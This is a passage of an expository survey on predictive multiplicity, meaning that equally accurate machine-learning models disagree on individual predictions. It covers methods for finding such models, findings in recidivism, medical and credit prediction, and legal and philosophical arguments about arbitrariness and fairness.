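A neural network's loss has many local minima, so retraining under a constraint does not guarantee finding the best model that meets it. The simplest alternative is to train with many random seeds and discard the networks whose loss is too high. This takes a full training run for each model, and the remaining networks may not disagree much.

Hsu and Calmon search deliberately for models that disagree. They start from a trained network, pick one case and one class, and change the weights in small steps to raise the probability the network assigns to that class for that case. They stop when the overall loss reaches the limit, then repeat the process from the original network for each remaining class. This method suits Rashomon capacity because the capacity for any one case depends on at most as many models as there are classes.

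On data about income, recidivism, school mathematics and images, this search found higher capacities than training 100 networks from different seeds did. It may still understate the true capacity, because small steps from one network may not lead to the most extreme good model. It is also slow, because it would have to adjust the weights 100,000 times for 10,000 test images in ten classes.

The JPMorgan researchers find new models without further training. Dropout, which randomly removes units from a network, is normally used during training to reduce overfitting. They apply it to the trained network instead, so each random removal produces a slightly different model. In another version, they multiply the weights by random numbers close to 1. The analyst then only has to measure each new model's loss and keep the models within the tolerance.

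Linear regression shows why many of these models stay close to the original in loss. Assume that the features are uncorrelated and scaled so that removing weight $w_i$ raises the loss by $w_i^2$. If each weight has a probability $p$ of removal, the expected rise is $p\|w\|^2$. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average,

$$\Pr(\text{rise} > \varepsilon) \le \frac{p\,\|w\|^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

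With $\|w\|^2 = 1$, a removal rate of 1% and a tolerance of 0.1, at least 90% of the new models are in the Rashomon set. The paper also proves a bound for neural networks, but it grows exponentially with the number of layers, so measuring the loss remains important.

The researchers tested the method on six financial and medical data sets, using networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Producing a model by dropout was 29 to 306 times as fast as retraining. It was 1,100 to 5,300 times as fast as Hsu and Calmon's method on the four data sets where they timed both. Hsu and Calmon's method found the most disagreement, and dropout usually found more than retraining at the same loss. On the bank-marketing and mammography data, retraining found almost no ambiguity, while dropout found a considerable amount.

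This ranking can change for very large networks. Dropout only produces models near the network it started from, so it may miss solutions that training from new seeds would reach. The researchers suggest training a few networks from different seeds and applying dropout to each. That still requires access to the weights, which outsiders often don't have.

### Which source of randomness to vary

The results of retraining also depend on what changes from run to run. The experiments in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* trained networks in groups of 100. Three groups each varied one factor (the starting weights, the order of the data, or the units dropped during training) and held the other two fixed. A fourth group varied all three.

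On three data sets of spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms, changing the starting weights usually produced fewer near-equal models, but these disagreed more, as measured by ambiguity. Fewer networks came within a given tolerance of the best one because test accuracy varied more. On the spoken letters, its standard deviation was about 1.6 points when the starting weights changed and 0.9 when only the dropped units changed. Varying everything gave results similar to those from varying the starting weights alone. A developer who fixed the starting weights and only reshuffled the data could therefore collect many good models and still underestimate how much good models disagree.

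The differences were smaller for images, where ambiguity depended more on the task. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and generally stayed below 20% on pictures of clothing. The image networks also had a different design, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the network.

A pool of 100 models gave a fairly stable estimate of the share of models within the tolerance. Across resampled pools, the typical standard deviation of that share was 3.2 percentage points with 100 models and 9.7 with ten. However, 100 models may still be too few to find rare conflicts.

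### Searching across model classes

In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) search several model classes at once, including trees, neural networks and linear models. They also vary the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the maximum depth of a tree. They compare every model with the best one from any class, so the set excludes a whole class if even its best model falls too far short.

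Testing every setting would take a lot of computation. The experiments with the TruVaRImp algorithm had 8,000 candidate settings per class, up to 48,000 in all, and evaluating one setting took 100 training runs. TruVaRImp evaluates a few settings and fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of the rest, with a margin of uncertainty for each. At each step, it evaluates the setting that should most reduce the uncertainty about which setting is best and which are close enough to the best. Once a setting's predicted score is clearly on one side of the limit for being close enough, the algorithm classifies it.

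To check the results, Ewald and colleagues evaluated all the candidates on nine data sets. On average, TruVaRImp identified the members of the Rashomon set more accurately than random search or methods that look only for the best model.

They also compared its results with the complete sets of trees from TreeFARMS. On the breast-cancer and car-evaluation data, none of these sparse trees was good enough to enter the cross-class set. On the COMPAS data, the cross-class set included models from every class, among them 178 boosted-tree models, 66 neural networks and 33 CART trees. It predicted better than the set of trees and had a higher Rashomon capacity. On the other data sets, the trees tended to have the higher capacity but predicted worse. Some of the disagreement in a complete set of trees may therefore come from models that a developer willing to use another model class would reject.

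This wider search is also less thorough within each class, because it considers only the model that training produces at each setting. It would miss most of the millions of trees that TreeFARMS can list. Ewald and colleagues used a tolerance of 5% of the best score throughout and did not study how changing it would affect the mix of classes.

### Getting by with fewer models

A large collection of models isn't very useful if most of them are nearly alike. Hsu and Calmon pick a smaller group by repeatedly adding the model that raises average Rashomon capacity the most. On the COMPAS data, ten networks chosen this way reproduced nearly all the variation among 163 networks.

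Li, Barnard and Deng (2024) argue in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* that a sampler should return a small number of valid models that differ in which features they rely on. It should also work with any reference model and any loss. TreeFARMS meets neither requirement, since it returns every model in the set and works only for trees.

Their later paper, *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, tests a sampler built to these requirements on one artificial problem and five real data sets. The sampler covered at least as wide a range of explanations as exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS, with up to about 100 times fewer models. Someone who wants to know which features good models can rely on may therefore have far fewer models to examine. But models chosen for their different explanations may still make the same predictions, so a small sample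 of this kind could miss many of the people for whom good models make conflicting predictions.

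## How many decisions depend on the choice of model in credit, medicine and criminal justice

In studies of real predictions, the choice of model affects anywhere from about 1% to 96% of people. The range is wide partly because models disagree more on some problems than on others, and partly because researchers count different things, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated. The earliest counts come from criminal justice, where researchers can reuse public records of American defendants.

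### Recidivism

Marx and colleagues drew eight data sets from the COMPAS records and two US Department of Justice studies, one of felony defendants in large urban counties and one of prisoners released in 1994. The data sets ranged from 5,380 to 114,522 people, with 18 to 22 features each. The outcomes included rearrest for any crime, rearrest for a violent or drug-related crime, and failure to appear in court. At a tolerance of one percentage point, 4% to 53% of people, depending on the data set, would get the opposite prediction from at least one near-equal linear classifier.

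The best of these linear classifiers were weak, with error rates of 31% to 38%. A coin flip would have been wrong half the time, because the researchers repeated cases of the rarer outcome until both outcomes were equally common. The classifiers' high error rates leave a lot of room for disagreement. On COMPAS, the error rate would have allowed a single replacement model to change up to 66% of predictions, although the actual maximum was 17%.

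Marx and colleagues also searched the near-equal COMPAS models for the smallest gap in accuracy between African-Americans and other ethnic groups. They found 102 models with a gap within one percentage point of the smallest, so this second criterion did not settle the choice either.

When the outcome was violent rearrest, the choice of model could reverse the prediction for 72.9% of African-Americans but only 37.2% of Caucasians.

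*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a newer study by Ashwin Singh and Carlos Castillo, found much more agreement. It concerns RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. The data cover 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 features for each. The outcome is a return to prison for a new crime within five years. Singh and Castillo prefer this to rearrest because police often arrest some groups more than others.

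Singh and Castillo used the prisons' own model only as a baseline for accuracy and for differences in error rates between groups. To study multiplicity, they searched for new scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for each feature. They collected 78 whose error was within about one percentage point of the best they had found, and compared their predictions for 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random disagreed about a random person 9% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. The scoring system they started the search from was wrong about 35% of the time on these people, and a group of models with that error rate could disagree as often as 46% of the time.

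Singh and Castillo conclude that multiplicity was limited in this case. But the 91% is an average over everyone, including the roughly 70% of people about whom all the models agree. For the other 30% or so, two random models disagree about a given person roughly 30% of the time, the same rate as when 14 of the 78 models dissent. By Marx and colleagues' measure, some model in the collection would reverse the prediction for about 30% of people, which is well within the older range of 4% to 53%.

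Singh and Castillo give two reasons for the high average agreement. The first is that the models' mistakes largely overlap, even though the points they give to each feature vary a lot. The second is that the models had to meet more conditions than those in earlier studies. Adding adverse indicators could never lower the predicted risk, and error rates had to be similar across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The search may also have raised agreement, because it kept at most ten models from each of ten starting points and used the same training data throughout. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that they cannot tell from their collection whether some other good model would reverse a given person's prediction.

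### Cooper and colleagues' resampled models

Cooper and colleagues varied the training data. For each of ten random splits of the COMPAS records, they set some people aside for testing, resampled the rest 101 times and trained a random forest on each sample. They then calculated each test person's self-consistency, the chance that two of the forests agree about that person.

About half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 forests predicted a different outcome from the majority. For nearly a quarter, self-consistency was close to 0.5. The forests were almost evenly split on these people, so one picked at random would be about equally likely to give either prediction.

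The average error rates gave little sign of this, since they differed only slightly between racial groups. Self-consistency was almost the same across those groups too. In Old Adult, a benchmark that uses American census records to predict income, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women. The average distance between the two groups' self-consistency distributions was 0.127, on a scale from 0.5 to 1.

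Fairness research usually compares groups' error rates under a single model, which can be misleading. Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, constructed an example in which two classifiers are both 80% accurate but disagree on 29% of cases. One group's false positive rate is 32 percentage points higher than the other's under the first classifier and 25 points lower under the second.

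Cooper and colleagues therefore combine the resampled models and make no prediction when self-consistency is too low. On most of the standard benchmarks, error rates were then close to equal across groups without any method designed to equalize them, and overall accuracy improved. The researchers conclude that much of the unfairness reported on these benchmarks is unreliable, and that methods designed to remove it are often unnecessary there.

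The gap between two groups' false positive rates can shrink when people whose predictions depend on the choice of model are excluded. Suppose that, among people who do not reoffend, nearly every model wrongly flags 10% of each group. About half the models flag each person in another 30% of the first group and 20% of the second. A single model then flags about 25% of the first group and 20% of the second, a gap of five points. Excluding the people on whom the models disagree leaves 70 of every 100 people in the first group and 80 of every 100 in the second, with 10 flagged in each. The rates fall to 14.3% and 12.5%, a gap of 1.8 points, but they leave out the 30% of the first group and 20% of the second whose predictions depend on the choice of model.

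But the first group now has more people without a prediction. If a judge releases all of them, the group benefits, and if the judge detains them, the group is worse off than before. So a small gap among the remaining predictions is not enough to judge fairness. The problem is less serious when self-consistency is identical across racial groups, as on COMPAS, and more serious when groups differ as they do on Old Adult.

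The finding also comes from benchmarks, and courts and lenders may still treat groups unequally in practice, for instance because arrest records already reflect unequal policing. Self-consistency does not take the recorded outcomes into account, so it cannot detect that kind of bias.

Ali and colleagues would look for unfairness in the cases that Cooper and colleagues set aside, where good models disagree. They argue that when all good models make the same mistake, the cause is noise that nobody can remove, while mistakes on contested cases come from not knowing which model is best. They would therefore equalise error rates between groups only among the contested cases. The argument depends on a hypothesis class flexible enough to fit the true pattern. Otherwise, all the models may share a mistake that a better class would avoid.

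### Medicine

Watson-Daniels and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to medical and other data. They counted a person as affected if some model with a log loss within 0.01 of the best model's would change the person's predicted risk by at least 20 percentage points.

| Prediction | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, from mammography | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
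| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

For almost every sleep apnea patient, some good model gives a very different risk estimate, but no single good model does so for more than 1.2% of patients. A clinic that replaced its model with any other in the set would therefore change few patients' estimates by that much, but it could not tell which patients would be affected without knowing the new model.

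In medical imaging, the number of decisions that depend on the choice of neural network varies by task. For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks. Their main comparison used 1,000 of these, with 50 for each combination of five kinds of image and four network designs. All the networks started from weights trained on everyday photographs. Within each group of 50, only the random starting weights of the last layer differed.

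The share of test images on which the 50 networks did not all agree on a diagnosis ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. The blood-cell networks were about 99% accurate and were trained on nearly 12,000 images, while the ultrasound networks were about 88% accurate and were trained on 546.

Lockfisch and colleagues treated two networks as equally good if the 95% confidence intervals for their error rates overlapped. By that standard, all but two of the 1,000 networks counted as equal to the best in their group. But the ultrasound test set had only 156 images. The best network in the group with 50% instability misclassified 11 of them, and another could misclassify 27 and still count as equal.

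A more sensitive test, which compares two networks image by image, distinguished more of them, and only 59% of the other networks in that group were indistinguishable from the best one. But the top score among 50 networks on a small test set is probably due partly to luck. When the researchers compared the others with the network they had originally tuned, 98% were indistinguishable from it. Some of the 50% instability may therefore come from networks that really are worse, but probably not most of it.

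Larger networks agreed more often only where they were also more accurate. On breast ultrasound, moving from 5.3 million to 19.5 million parameters raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of images on which all the networks agreed by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, accuracy and overall agreement hardly changed, but 5.2% of cases switched between full agreement and disagreement. If a hospital switched to a larger network, its overall figures could stay the same while the set of patients whose diagnosis depends on the choice of network changed.

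The networks were also often unanimous and wrong, particularly on the X-rays. Lockfisch and colleagues attribute this to biases that the networks share. If they are right, Ali and colleagues cannot treat every unanimous mistake as irreducible noise. The study covers only the networks' outputs, not how often a conflicting diagnosis would change a patient's treatment.

Newer clinical studies look for patient groups whose predictions depend most on the model. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), 5.7% of subgroups showed a gap between a random forest and a logistic regression. Among five models, 42.4% showed a gap between at least one pair. Part of this increase comes from comparing ten pairs of models instead of one, and some of the five models were not accurate enough to count as near-equal.

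The same study ranked subgroups by how vulnerable they were, then repeated the ranking on separate data. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.032, so the first barely predicted the second. Results also differed between hospitals. A hospital that finds one group of patients especially vulnerable should therefore check the finding on new data before acting on it.

### Credit

In credit, the FICO comparison by Rudin and colleagues shows more about the models' reasons than about how many decisions depend on the choice of model. The additive model is the most accurate. Only logistic regression comes within one percentage point of it, but every other kind of model except the random forest comes within two.

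The models' accuracies only loosely limit how many applicants they would treat differently. Logistic regression and the additive model must disagree on at least 0.7% of applicants, the difference between their accuracies, and could disagree on as many as 53.1%, the sum of their error rates. Finding the true share requires comparing their predictions for each applicant.

The models do rank the variables differently. Marx and colleagues point out that a rejected applicant could get contradictory explanations from equally good models. The logistic regression's explanation might lead her to pay down her credit cards, while the additive model's might lead her to stop applying for new ones. But these rankings describe each model as a whole, and the main reason for one applicant's rejection may not be the top-ranked variable.

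The FICO data may also be unusually hard to predict. Rudin and colleagues think the data cover a group at high risk of default, with about as many defaulters as non-defaulters. A lender with many obviously safe applicants would probably see less disagreement between models.

Larger data sets would give better estimates of how many decisions depend on the choice of model. Cooper and colleagues released software that prepares American mortgage records, collected under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, for this kind of research. They did so because predictions vary so much on small benchmarks that conclusions about fairness become unreliable.

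Lenders also forecast amounts over time, such as how much of a defaulted loan they will recover. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists recovery rates among the forecasts for which researchers have begun to study multiplicity. Its experiments used 19 neural network designs on 11 varied public data sets. Near-equal models often predicted changes in opposite directions. The amount they disagreed at individual dates was largely unrelated to the amount they disagreed about the course of the whole forecast. A lender that compares models only one month at a time could therefore miss that one predicts rising recoveries and another falling ones.

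### Who is most affected, and why

People near the decision boundary are the most exposed. A linear classifier compares a person's score $w \cdot x$ with a threshold $t$. Changing the weights by $u$ changes the score by $u \cdot x$, and the prediction can flip only if

$$|u \cdot x| \ge |w \cdot x - t|.$$

The right-hand side is the person's distance from the threshold in score points. In the Catalan data, disagreement was concentrated among people near the threshold.

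The formula also explains why unusual people are at risk of ambiguous predictions. If someone's features are far from the average, the same change in weights can move their score further. In artificial data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that outliers near the boundary were especially likely to be ambiguous, while outliers far from it were much less likely to be, because their scores had to move further to cross it.

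Predicted risks show a similar pattern, partly because of how changes are measured. Adding 1 to the log-odds moves a risk of 50% to 73%, but a risk of 5% only to 12.5%. A rule that counts changes of at least 20 points therefore picks out people near 50%. In one analysis by Watson-Daniels and colleagues, which used a tolerance on ranking accuracy instead of log loss, every mammography patient with a baseline risk between 45% and 55% was ambiguous. They caution that the practical importance of a change depends on whether the risk can cross the level at which someone acts. If doctors order a biopsy at 10%, a change from 5% to 12.5% could matter more to a patient than one from 50% to 73%.

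Small groups are exposed because changing their predictions costs a model little. Suppose a group makes up a share $s$ of the data, a fraction $r$ of its members have the outcome, and the model correctly gives them all a risk of $r$. If another model gives them a risk of $q$ and leaves everyone else's risk alone, the average log loss rises by

$$s\left[r\ln\frac{r}{q} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-q}\right].$$

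For $r$ = 30% and $q$ = 50%, the bracket equals 0.082. With a tolerance of 0.01, the second model can overstate the risk of everyone in the group by 20 percentage points and still stay in the Rashomon set, as long as the group makes up less than about 12% of the data.

The choice of model can matter most for a person with a unique combination of features, provided the model is flexible enough to change that person's predicted risk alone. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of people who shared their exact features with more than 20 others were ambiguous. In data sets where the outcome was rare, ambiguity often affected the people who had it, who are also a small group.

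*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) summarises this earlier work as showing that disagreement disproportionately affects minority groups. The results for particular ethnic groups are less uniform. When Watson-Daniels and colleagues predicted rearrest, ambiguity was 98% for Hispanics, 49% for Caucasians and 39% for African-Americans. The Hispanic figure fits the argument about small groups, but African-Americans were the least affected of the three. Marx and colleagues, who predicted violent rearrest, found African-Americans much more affected than Caucasians, while Cooper and colleagues found almost no difference by race on COMPAS. Which group is most affected seems to depend on the outcome, the model class and the measure, so a developer has to check for each new system.

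### Why the percentages cannot be compared

Three studies of COMPAS arrive at figures of around one half, but each figure means something different.

| Study and data | Models compared | How good a model must be | Who counts as affected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues, COMPAS | All linear classifiers | Error within 1 point of the best | Anyone whose prediction some model reverses | 44% |
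| Watson-Daniels and colleagues, COMPAS | All logistic regressions | Log loss within 0.01 of the best | Anyone whose risk some model moves by 20 points | 51.4% |
| Cooper and colleagues, COMPAS | 101 random forests, resampled data | No requirement | Anyone about whom at least 19 forests dissent | About 50% |
| Singh and Castillo, Catalonia | 78 scoring systems | Error within about 1 point, similar across groups | Anyone about whom some model dissents | About 30% |
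| Lockfisch and colleagues, breast ultrasound | 50 neural networks | Error up to about 11 points above the best | Any image on which some network dissents | 50% |
| Lockfisch and colleagues, blood cells | 50 neural networks | Error up to 0.7 points above the best | Any image on which some network dissents | 1.2% |

Cooper and colleagues' figure would have been higher than 50%, possibly much higher, if they had counted everyone for whom even one forest gave a different prediction. Marx and colleagues' figure would have been lower than 44% if they had counted only people for whom at least a fifth of all good linear classifiers gave a different prediction.

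The tolerances differ just as much. Error rate and log loss are on different scales, so a 1% tolerance means something different for each. Lockfisch and colleagues derive the tolerance from the size of the test set, which makes it about 15 times as wide for breast ultrasound as for blood cells. Some of the gap between 50% and 1.2% comes from this difference in tolerance, and some from the difficulty of the task.

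Studies also differ in whether they count people in the training data or new people. Marx and colleagues report ambiguity for the training data, where the search can tailor a model to each person. Singh and Castillo count people released after the training period. Comparisons are most reliable within a single study that changes one factor at a time.

### Does worst-case ambiguity exaggerate?

One objection to ambiguity is that it counts models no one would use, since the exact search fits a separate classifier to each person. The sleep apnea results strongly support this objection. Ambiguity there is 95.8%, yet switching to any one good model would change at most 1.2% of predicted risks by 20 points. The high agreement among the Catalan models also supports it.

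The COMPAS results are harder to dismiss. The replacement model that changed the most predictions had a training error of 33.6%, compared with 32.7% for the baseline. It reversed 16.8% of predictions in the training data and 15.1% among new people, so the disagreement was not just a product of fitting the model to particular defendants. The near-even splits that Cooper and colleagues found for almost a quarter of people came from ordinary training on resampled data, not from a search for extreme models.

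That study is an imperfect reply, because it did not check that each forest was near-equal to the best one, and resampling adds variation that a developer with one fixed data set would not see. But which defendants end up in that data set is partly a matter of chance. The Catalan study leaves out this source of variation, and its models had to satisfy extra conditions, so 91% agreement is probably too high for systems that developers choose on accuracy alone.

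Ambiguity may overstate how many predictions retraining would change, but on noisy data like the COMPAS records, retraining can still change many of them.

None of these figures directly measures how many decisions change, because a person usually makes the decision after seeing the prediction. Prison staff in Catalonia can overrule RisCanvi, but Singh and Castillo cite reports of cases in which staff lowered a high score and gave their reasons, and prosecutors then used the original score to oppose release.

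## Whether an arbitrary choice of model wrongs people, and what can be done

When a lender turns down a borrower whom an equally accurate model would have accepted, she can fairly ask why it used this model and not the other one. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, call this a "crisis in justifiability". Lenders usually justify a model by its accuracy, but accuracy justifies the other model just as well. The borrower's complaint has three premises and a conclusion:

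1. An equally good model would have decided her case differently.
2. Nothing in the evidence favours the model that the lender chose.
3. A decision that matters this much to someone needs a reason.
4. So the lender wronged her.

### Whether the evidence leaves a tie

The first premise is too easy to satisfy if it covers every possible model, including those that an exact search builds to reverse one person's prediction. A borrower with ten recent defaults could then make the same complaint as a borderline one. The premise supports a complaint only if a developer might plausibly have used the other model. This narrower premise still holds for many people, such as the nearly one in four COMPAS defendants on whom Cooper and colleagues' retrained forests split almost evenly.

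More accurate models might disagree less. Suppose a borrower's true chance of repaying is 90%. A model that predicts default for borrowers like her will be wrong 90% of the time instead of 10%, which lowers its accuracy on them by 80 percentage points. When two models disagree about such a borrower, one of them has that lower accuracy. If every borrower is this predictable and both models are within one percentage point of the lowest possible error rate, they can disagree about at most 2/80 of borrowers, or 2.5%. If each borrower's likelier outcome has a probability of only 55%, the loss is ten points and the models can disagree about up to 20%.

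Black and colleagues prove in general that as models approach the best possible predictor, they must also approach one another, provided that outcomes are more predictable than coin flips. They think real models are too far from the best possible predictor for this result to help. Developers often gain accuracy by using more flexible models, which are also more sensitive to small changes in training. Black and colleagues illustrate this with a straight boundary that classifies about 75% of cases correctly and a winding one that classifies 92% correctly. More cases lie close to the winding boundary, so more predictions could change when the model is retrained. However, two models that are each 92% accurate can disagree on at most 16% of cases, the sum of their error rates.

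Criteria other than accuracy could also decide between equally accurate models. A lender might prefer the model that relies most on things applicants can change, so that a rejected borrower can improve her chances. But several models may meet the extra criterion equally well, as Marx and colleagues found with fairness on COMPAS. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites evidence that extra criteria do not remove the problem for deep neural networks either, because they have so many parameters. The second premise is therefore often true for a single borderline borrower.

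### Whether anyone is owed a reason

Pauline Kim, a law professor whose argument Black and colleagues discuss, argues that no one is entitled to one particular model over an equally accurate alternative. She was defending employers who choose a model to reduce disparities between groups. An applicant who would have got the job under a different model cannot claim that the job was already his. By the same reasoning, a rejected borrower has no better claim to a model that would have accepted her than other applicants have to the one in use.

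Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, reject the third premise more directly. They argue that an isolated arbitrary decision by an employer or lender wrongs no one unless some other right requires a reason. To show this, they go through what people might mean by "arbitrary".

A decision might be called arbitrary because it is unpredictable, because no rule governs it, or because it is unreasonable. An employer who advertises certain qualifications and then unpredictably ignores them may wrong an applicant who relied on the advertisement, but that wrong is closer to a broken promise. The second sense doesn't fit algorithmic decisions, because an algorithm is a rule. In the third sense, whether a decision is arbitrary depends on whose interests the reasons for it must serve. If lenders have a duty to serve the public or the borrower, a lender who neglects it does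 wrong whether or not the decision is arbitrary. If the reasons need only serve the lender's own interests, the borrower's complaint would be that the lender failed to pursue its own profit efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason why the lender should owe her that.

To show that a lender's method is arbitrary in this sense, a borrower would have to show that another method would serve the lender better overall. A mistake in her own case is not enough, since every method makes some mistakes. Nor can she make her case with the other models in a Rashomon set, because they are only about as good as the one in use.

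Creel and Hellman also consider the principle that like cases should be treated alike. A lender that uses one fixed model for everyone applies the same rule to all. The borrower could reply that the rule gives different decisions to people who are equally likely to repay. Creel and Hellman hold that this only means the rule works less well than it could, which is again a complaint about the lender's efficiency.

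Creel and Hellman do see a wrong when the same rule excludes the same people everywhere. Suppose ten lenders each turn down 20% of the borrowers who would have repaid. If their mistakes are independent, about one good borrower in ten million is turned down by all ten. If they all use the same model, one in five is, although the average good borrower gets two refusals in both cases. Creel and Hellman think exclusion on this scale needs a justification even when the rule is accurate, and that there is none when the rule is arbitrary.

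Multiplicity therefore gives people some protection against being rejected everywhere. Black and colleagues note that lenders who all maximise accuracy may still end up with different models, so a borrower rejected by one can try another. This protection is weaker than the calculation suggests, because lenders often train on similar data and their models make similar mistakes. Ganesh and colleagues add that developers make many choices by convention, such as using a popular type of model without checking that it suits the task. These shared conventions make models more alike, although arbitrary choices such as the training seed can keep them different.

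Creel and Hellman think their argument extends beyond hiring and lending, but it is less convincing for courts and hospitals. A lender is allowed to pursue its own aims badly, but a judge isn't supposed to pursue her own aims at all. Creel and Hellman also make an exception for decisions that involve other rights, and a defendant's right to due process seems to be one of these. Ganesh and colleagues borrow the comparison of a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin. A developer who picks one of several equally good risk models without thinking has in effect flipped the coin in advance. They accept some arbitrariness in hiring, where applicants can try other companies, but not in law or medicine, where a person often gets one decision with no equivalent alternative.

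The public may be less tolerant of this kind of arbitrariness than Creel and Hellman are. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* cites work by Meyer and colleagues (2025) indicating that the people affected routinely perceive it as fundamentally unfair. The finding matters to a court or public agency that depends on people accepting its decisions, though it cannot settle whether those affected are wronged.

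The complaint is therefore strongest against a public body that makes a single serious decision which ordinary retraining of its model could have reversed, and weakest against one of many competing lenders. Even against such a lender, Black and colleagues have a more modest criticism that Kim's reply does not rebut. They call a choice arbitrary when someone makes it without consideration, perhaps without knowing that there was a choice. The borrower may not be entitled to a different model, but a lender that never checked for alternatives cannot explain to her why it used this one.

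### Choosing a less discriminatory model

The most direct answer is to search the Rashomon set for a model with some further merit. Most of the legal discussion concerns models that treat demographic groups more equally. Suppose one model approves 50% of one group and 35% of another, while an equally accurate model approves 48% and 40%. The impact ratio, which is the lower approval rate divided by the higher, is 70% for the first model and 83% for the second. Choosing the second model reduces the disparity without reducing accuracy.

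As Black and colleagues described US law in 2022, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from considering race, sex and certain other characteristics. Official commentary on the Act also prohibits practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, even if the lender did not intend the harm. A practice is exempt if it meets a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet equally well. An equally accurate model with a smaller disparity seems to be such a means, so a lender that fails to adopt one runs a legal risk.

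The second rule matters because the first is easy to satisfy without changing any decision. In one example that Black and colleagues cite, two credit models make the same prediction for every person in the data, but one relies on gender and the other on income and tax payments. Replacing the model that relies on gender with the other would comply with the ban on using sex but leave every woman's result unchanged.

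The legal pressure may have weakened since that account. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which are meant to prevent unintended disparities.

Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Multiplicity* that New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools to report the impact ratio. Under the four-fifths rule in federal hiring guidelines, an impact ratio below 80% suggests an adverse impact. In the example above, the first model would fail this test and the second would pass.

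In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue for a stronger duty: companies that use algorithms in housing, employment and credit should have to search for less discriminatory ones and adopt them. Equally accurate models almost always exist and can differ in their effect on groups, but a developer who considers only accuracy has no reason to look for the fairer one. There is some evidence that the search can succeed. Black, Raghavan and Barocas cite a study by Rodolfa and colleagues that reduced disparities in criminal justice, housing and education without losing accuracy.

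A fairer model gives the lender a reason for its choice, but it may leave individuals no better placed. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* summarises work by Long and colleagues (2023) showing that requiring equality between groups can make individual decisions more arbitrary. Suppose, for example, that every good model rejects 100 borderline applicants from one group, and the lender then has to approve ten of them to equalise approval rates. If the 100 are about equally risky, there are some 17 trillion ways to choose the ten, all about equally accurate and equally fair by the lender's measure. The choice of model, which made no difference to these applicants before, now determines which of them are approved.

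This does not show that the disparity should have stayed. None of the 100 is worse off than before, and ten are better off. But the lender now needs a reason for choosing these ten, and it cannot get one from a measure of fairness between groups.

### Allocations that no good model would make

Many decisions allocate something in fixed supply, such as job openings or medical care. Equally good models can lead to different sets of recipients, which Jain and colleagues (2025) call allocation multiplicity. This seems to allow a wide choice of fair allocations. For example, if 60 of 100 applicants are qualified for ten job openings, there are about 75 billion ways to fill the openings with qualified people.

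Jain and colleagues found in a healthcare case study that the Rashomon set did not provide the benefits expected of it. One reason is that methods for sampling good models are limited and may miss allocations that some good model would make. Another is the usual practice of always selecting the people with the lowest predicted risk. If every good model puts the same 12 of the 60 qualified applicants at the top in slightly different orders, at most 66 allocations are possible, and the other 48 applicants never get a place, whichever model the employer chooses.

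The third reason is that all the good models may rank some qualified people low. For example, this could happen to people who changed careers if the data contain little about them. Better sampling of the Rashomon set will not help these people, because no model in the set would select them. An employer could help them by collecting better information, or by drawing lots among everyone above a minimum standard instead of taking the top ten.

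The result also limits what a duty to search can achieve. A lender that searches thoroughly and finds no fairer model has shown only that its own data and model class do not yield one, but it may report that none exists.

### Models that only look fair

A developer who searches many models for the smallest disparity may choose one whose disparity only looks small by chance. Suppose a developer tests 100 models that all have a true gap of five percentage points between two groups, and the limited test data give each measured gap a standard error of two points. If the errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will typically be about zero. The developer would report in good faith that the model is fair, but the gap would reappear in use. Measuring the chosen model again on fresh data would reveal the gap.

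Ganesh and colleagues describe this as overfitting to a fairness metric and warn that people can also do it on purpose. The risk is greatest when a regulator reduces a broad principle to one number, because a company can then ignore the principle and search for a model that produces the right number. Chou and colleagues find that interested parties can choose among near-equal models to get the verdict they want in a particular case, and that current disclosure rules would often not reveal this.

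They recommend that experts who analyse a single case, for example as court witnesses, register in advance which models they will try. None of the 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards they reviewed requires this. For models that companies keep updating, they recommend storing dated versions, so that a company has to defend a contested decision with the model that made it. They also found that checking several measures of performance at once reduced the opportunity to pick a convenient model but did not remove it.

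### Voting, and declining to predict

A developer can combine many models instead of choosing one. Breiman recommended this for accuracy, but voting also makes a decision depend less on luck. Suppose 60% of training runs would produce a model that approves a certain borrower. A single run gives her a 60% chance of approval. A majority vote of 101 independently trained models would approve her 98% of the time, so retraining all 101 would rarely change her result.

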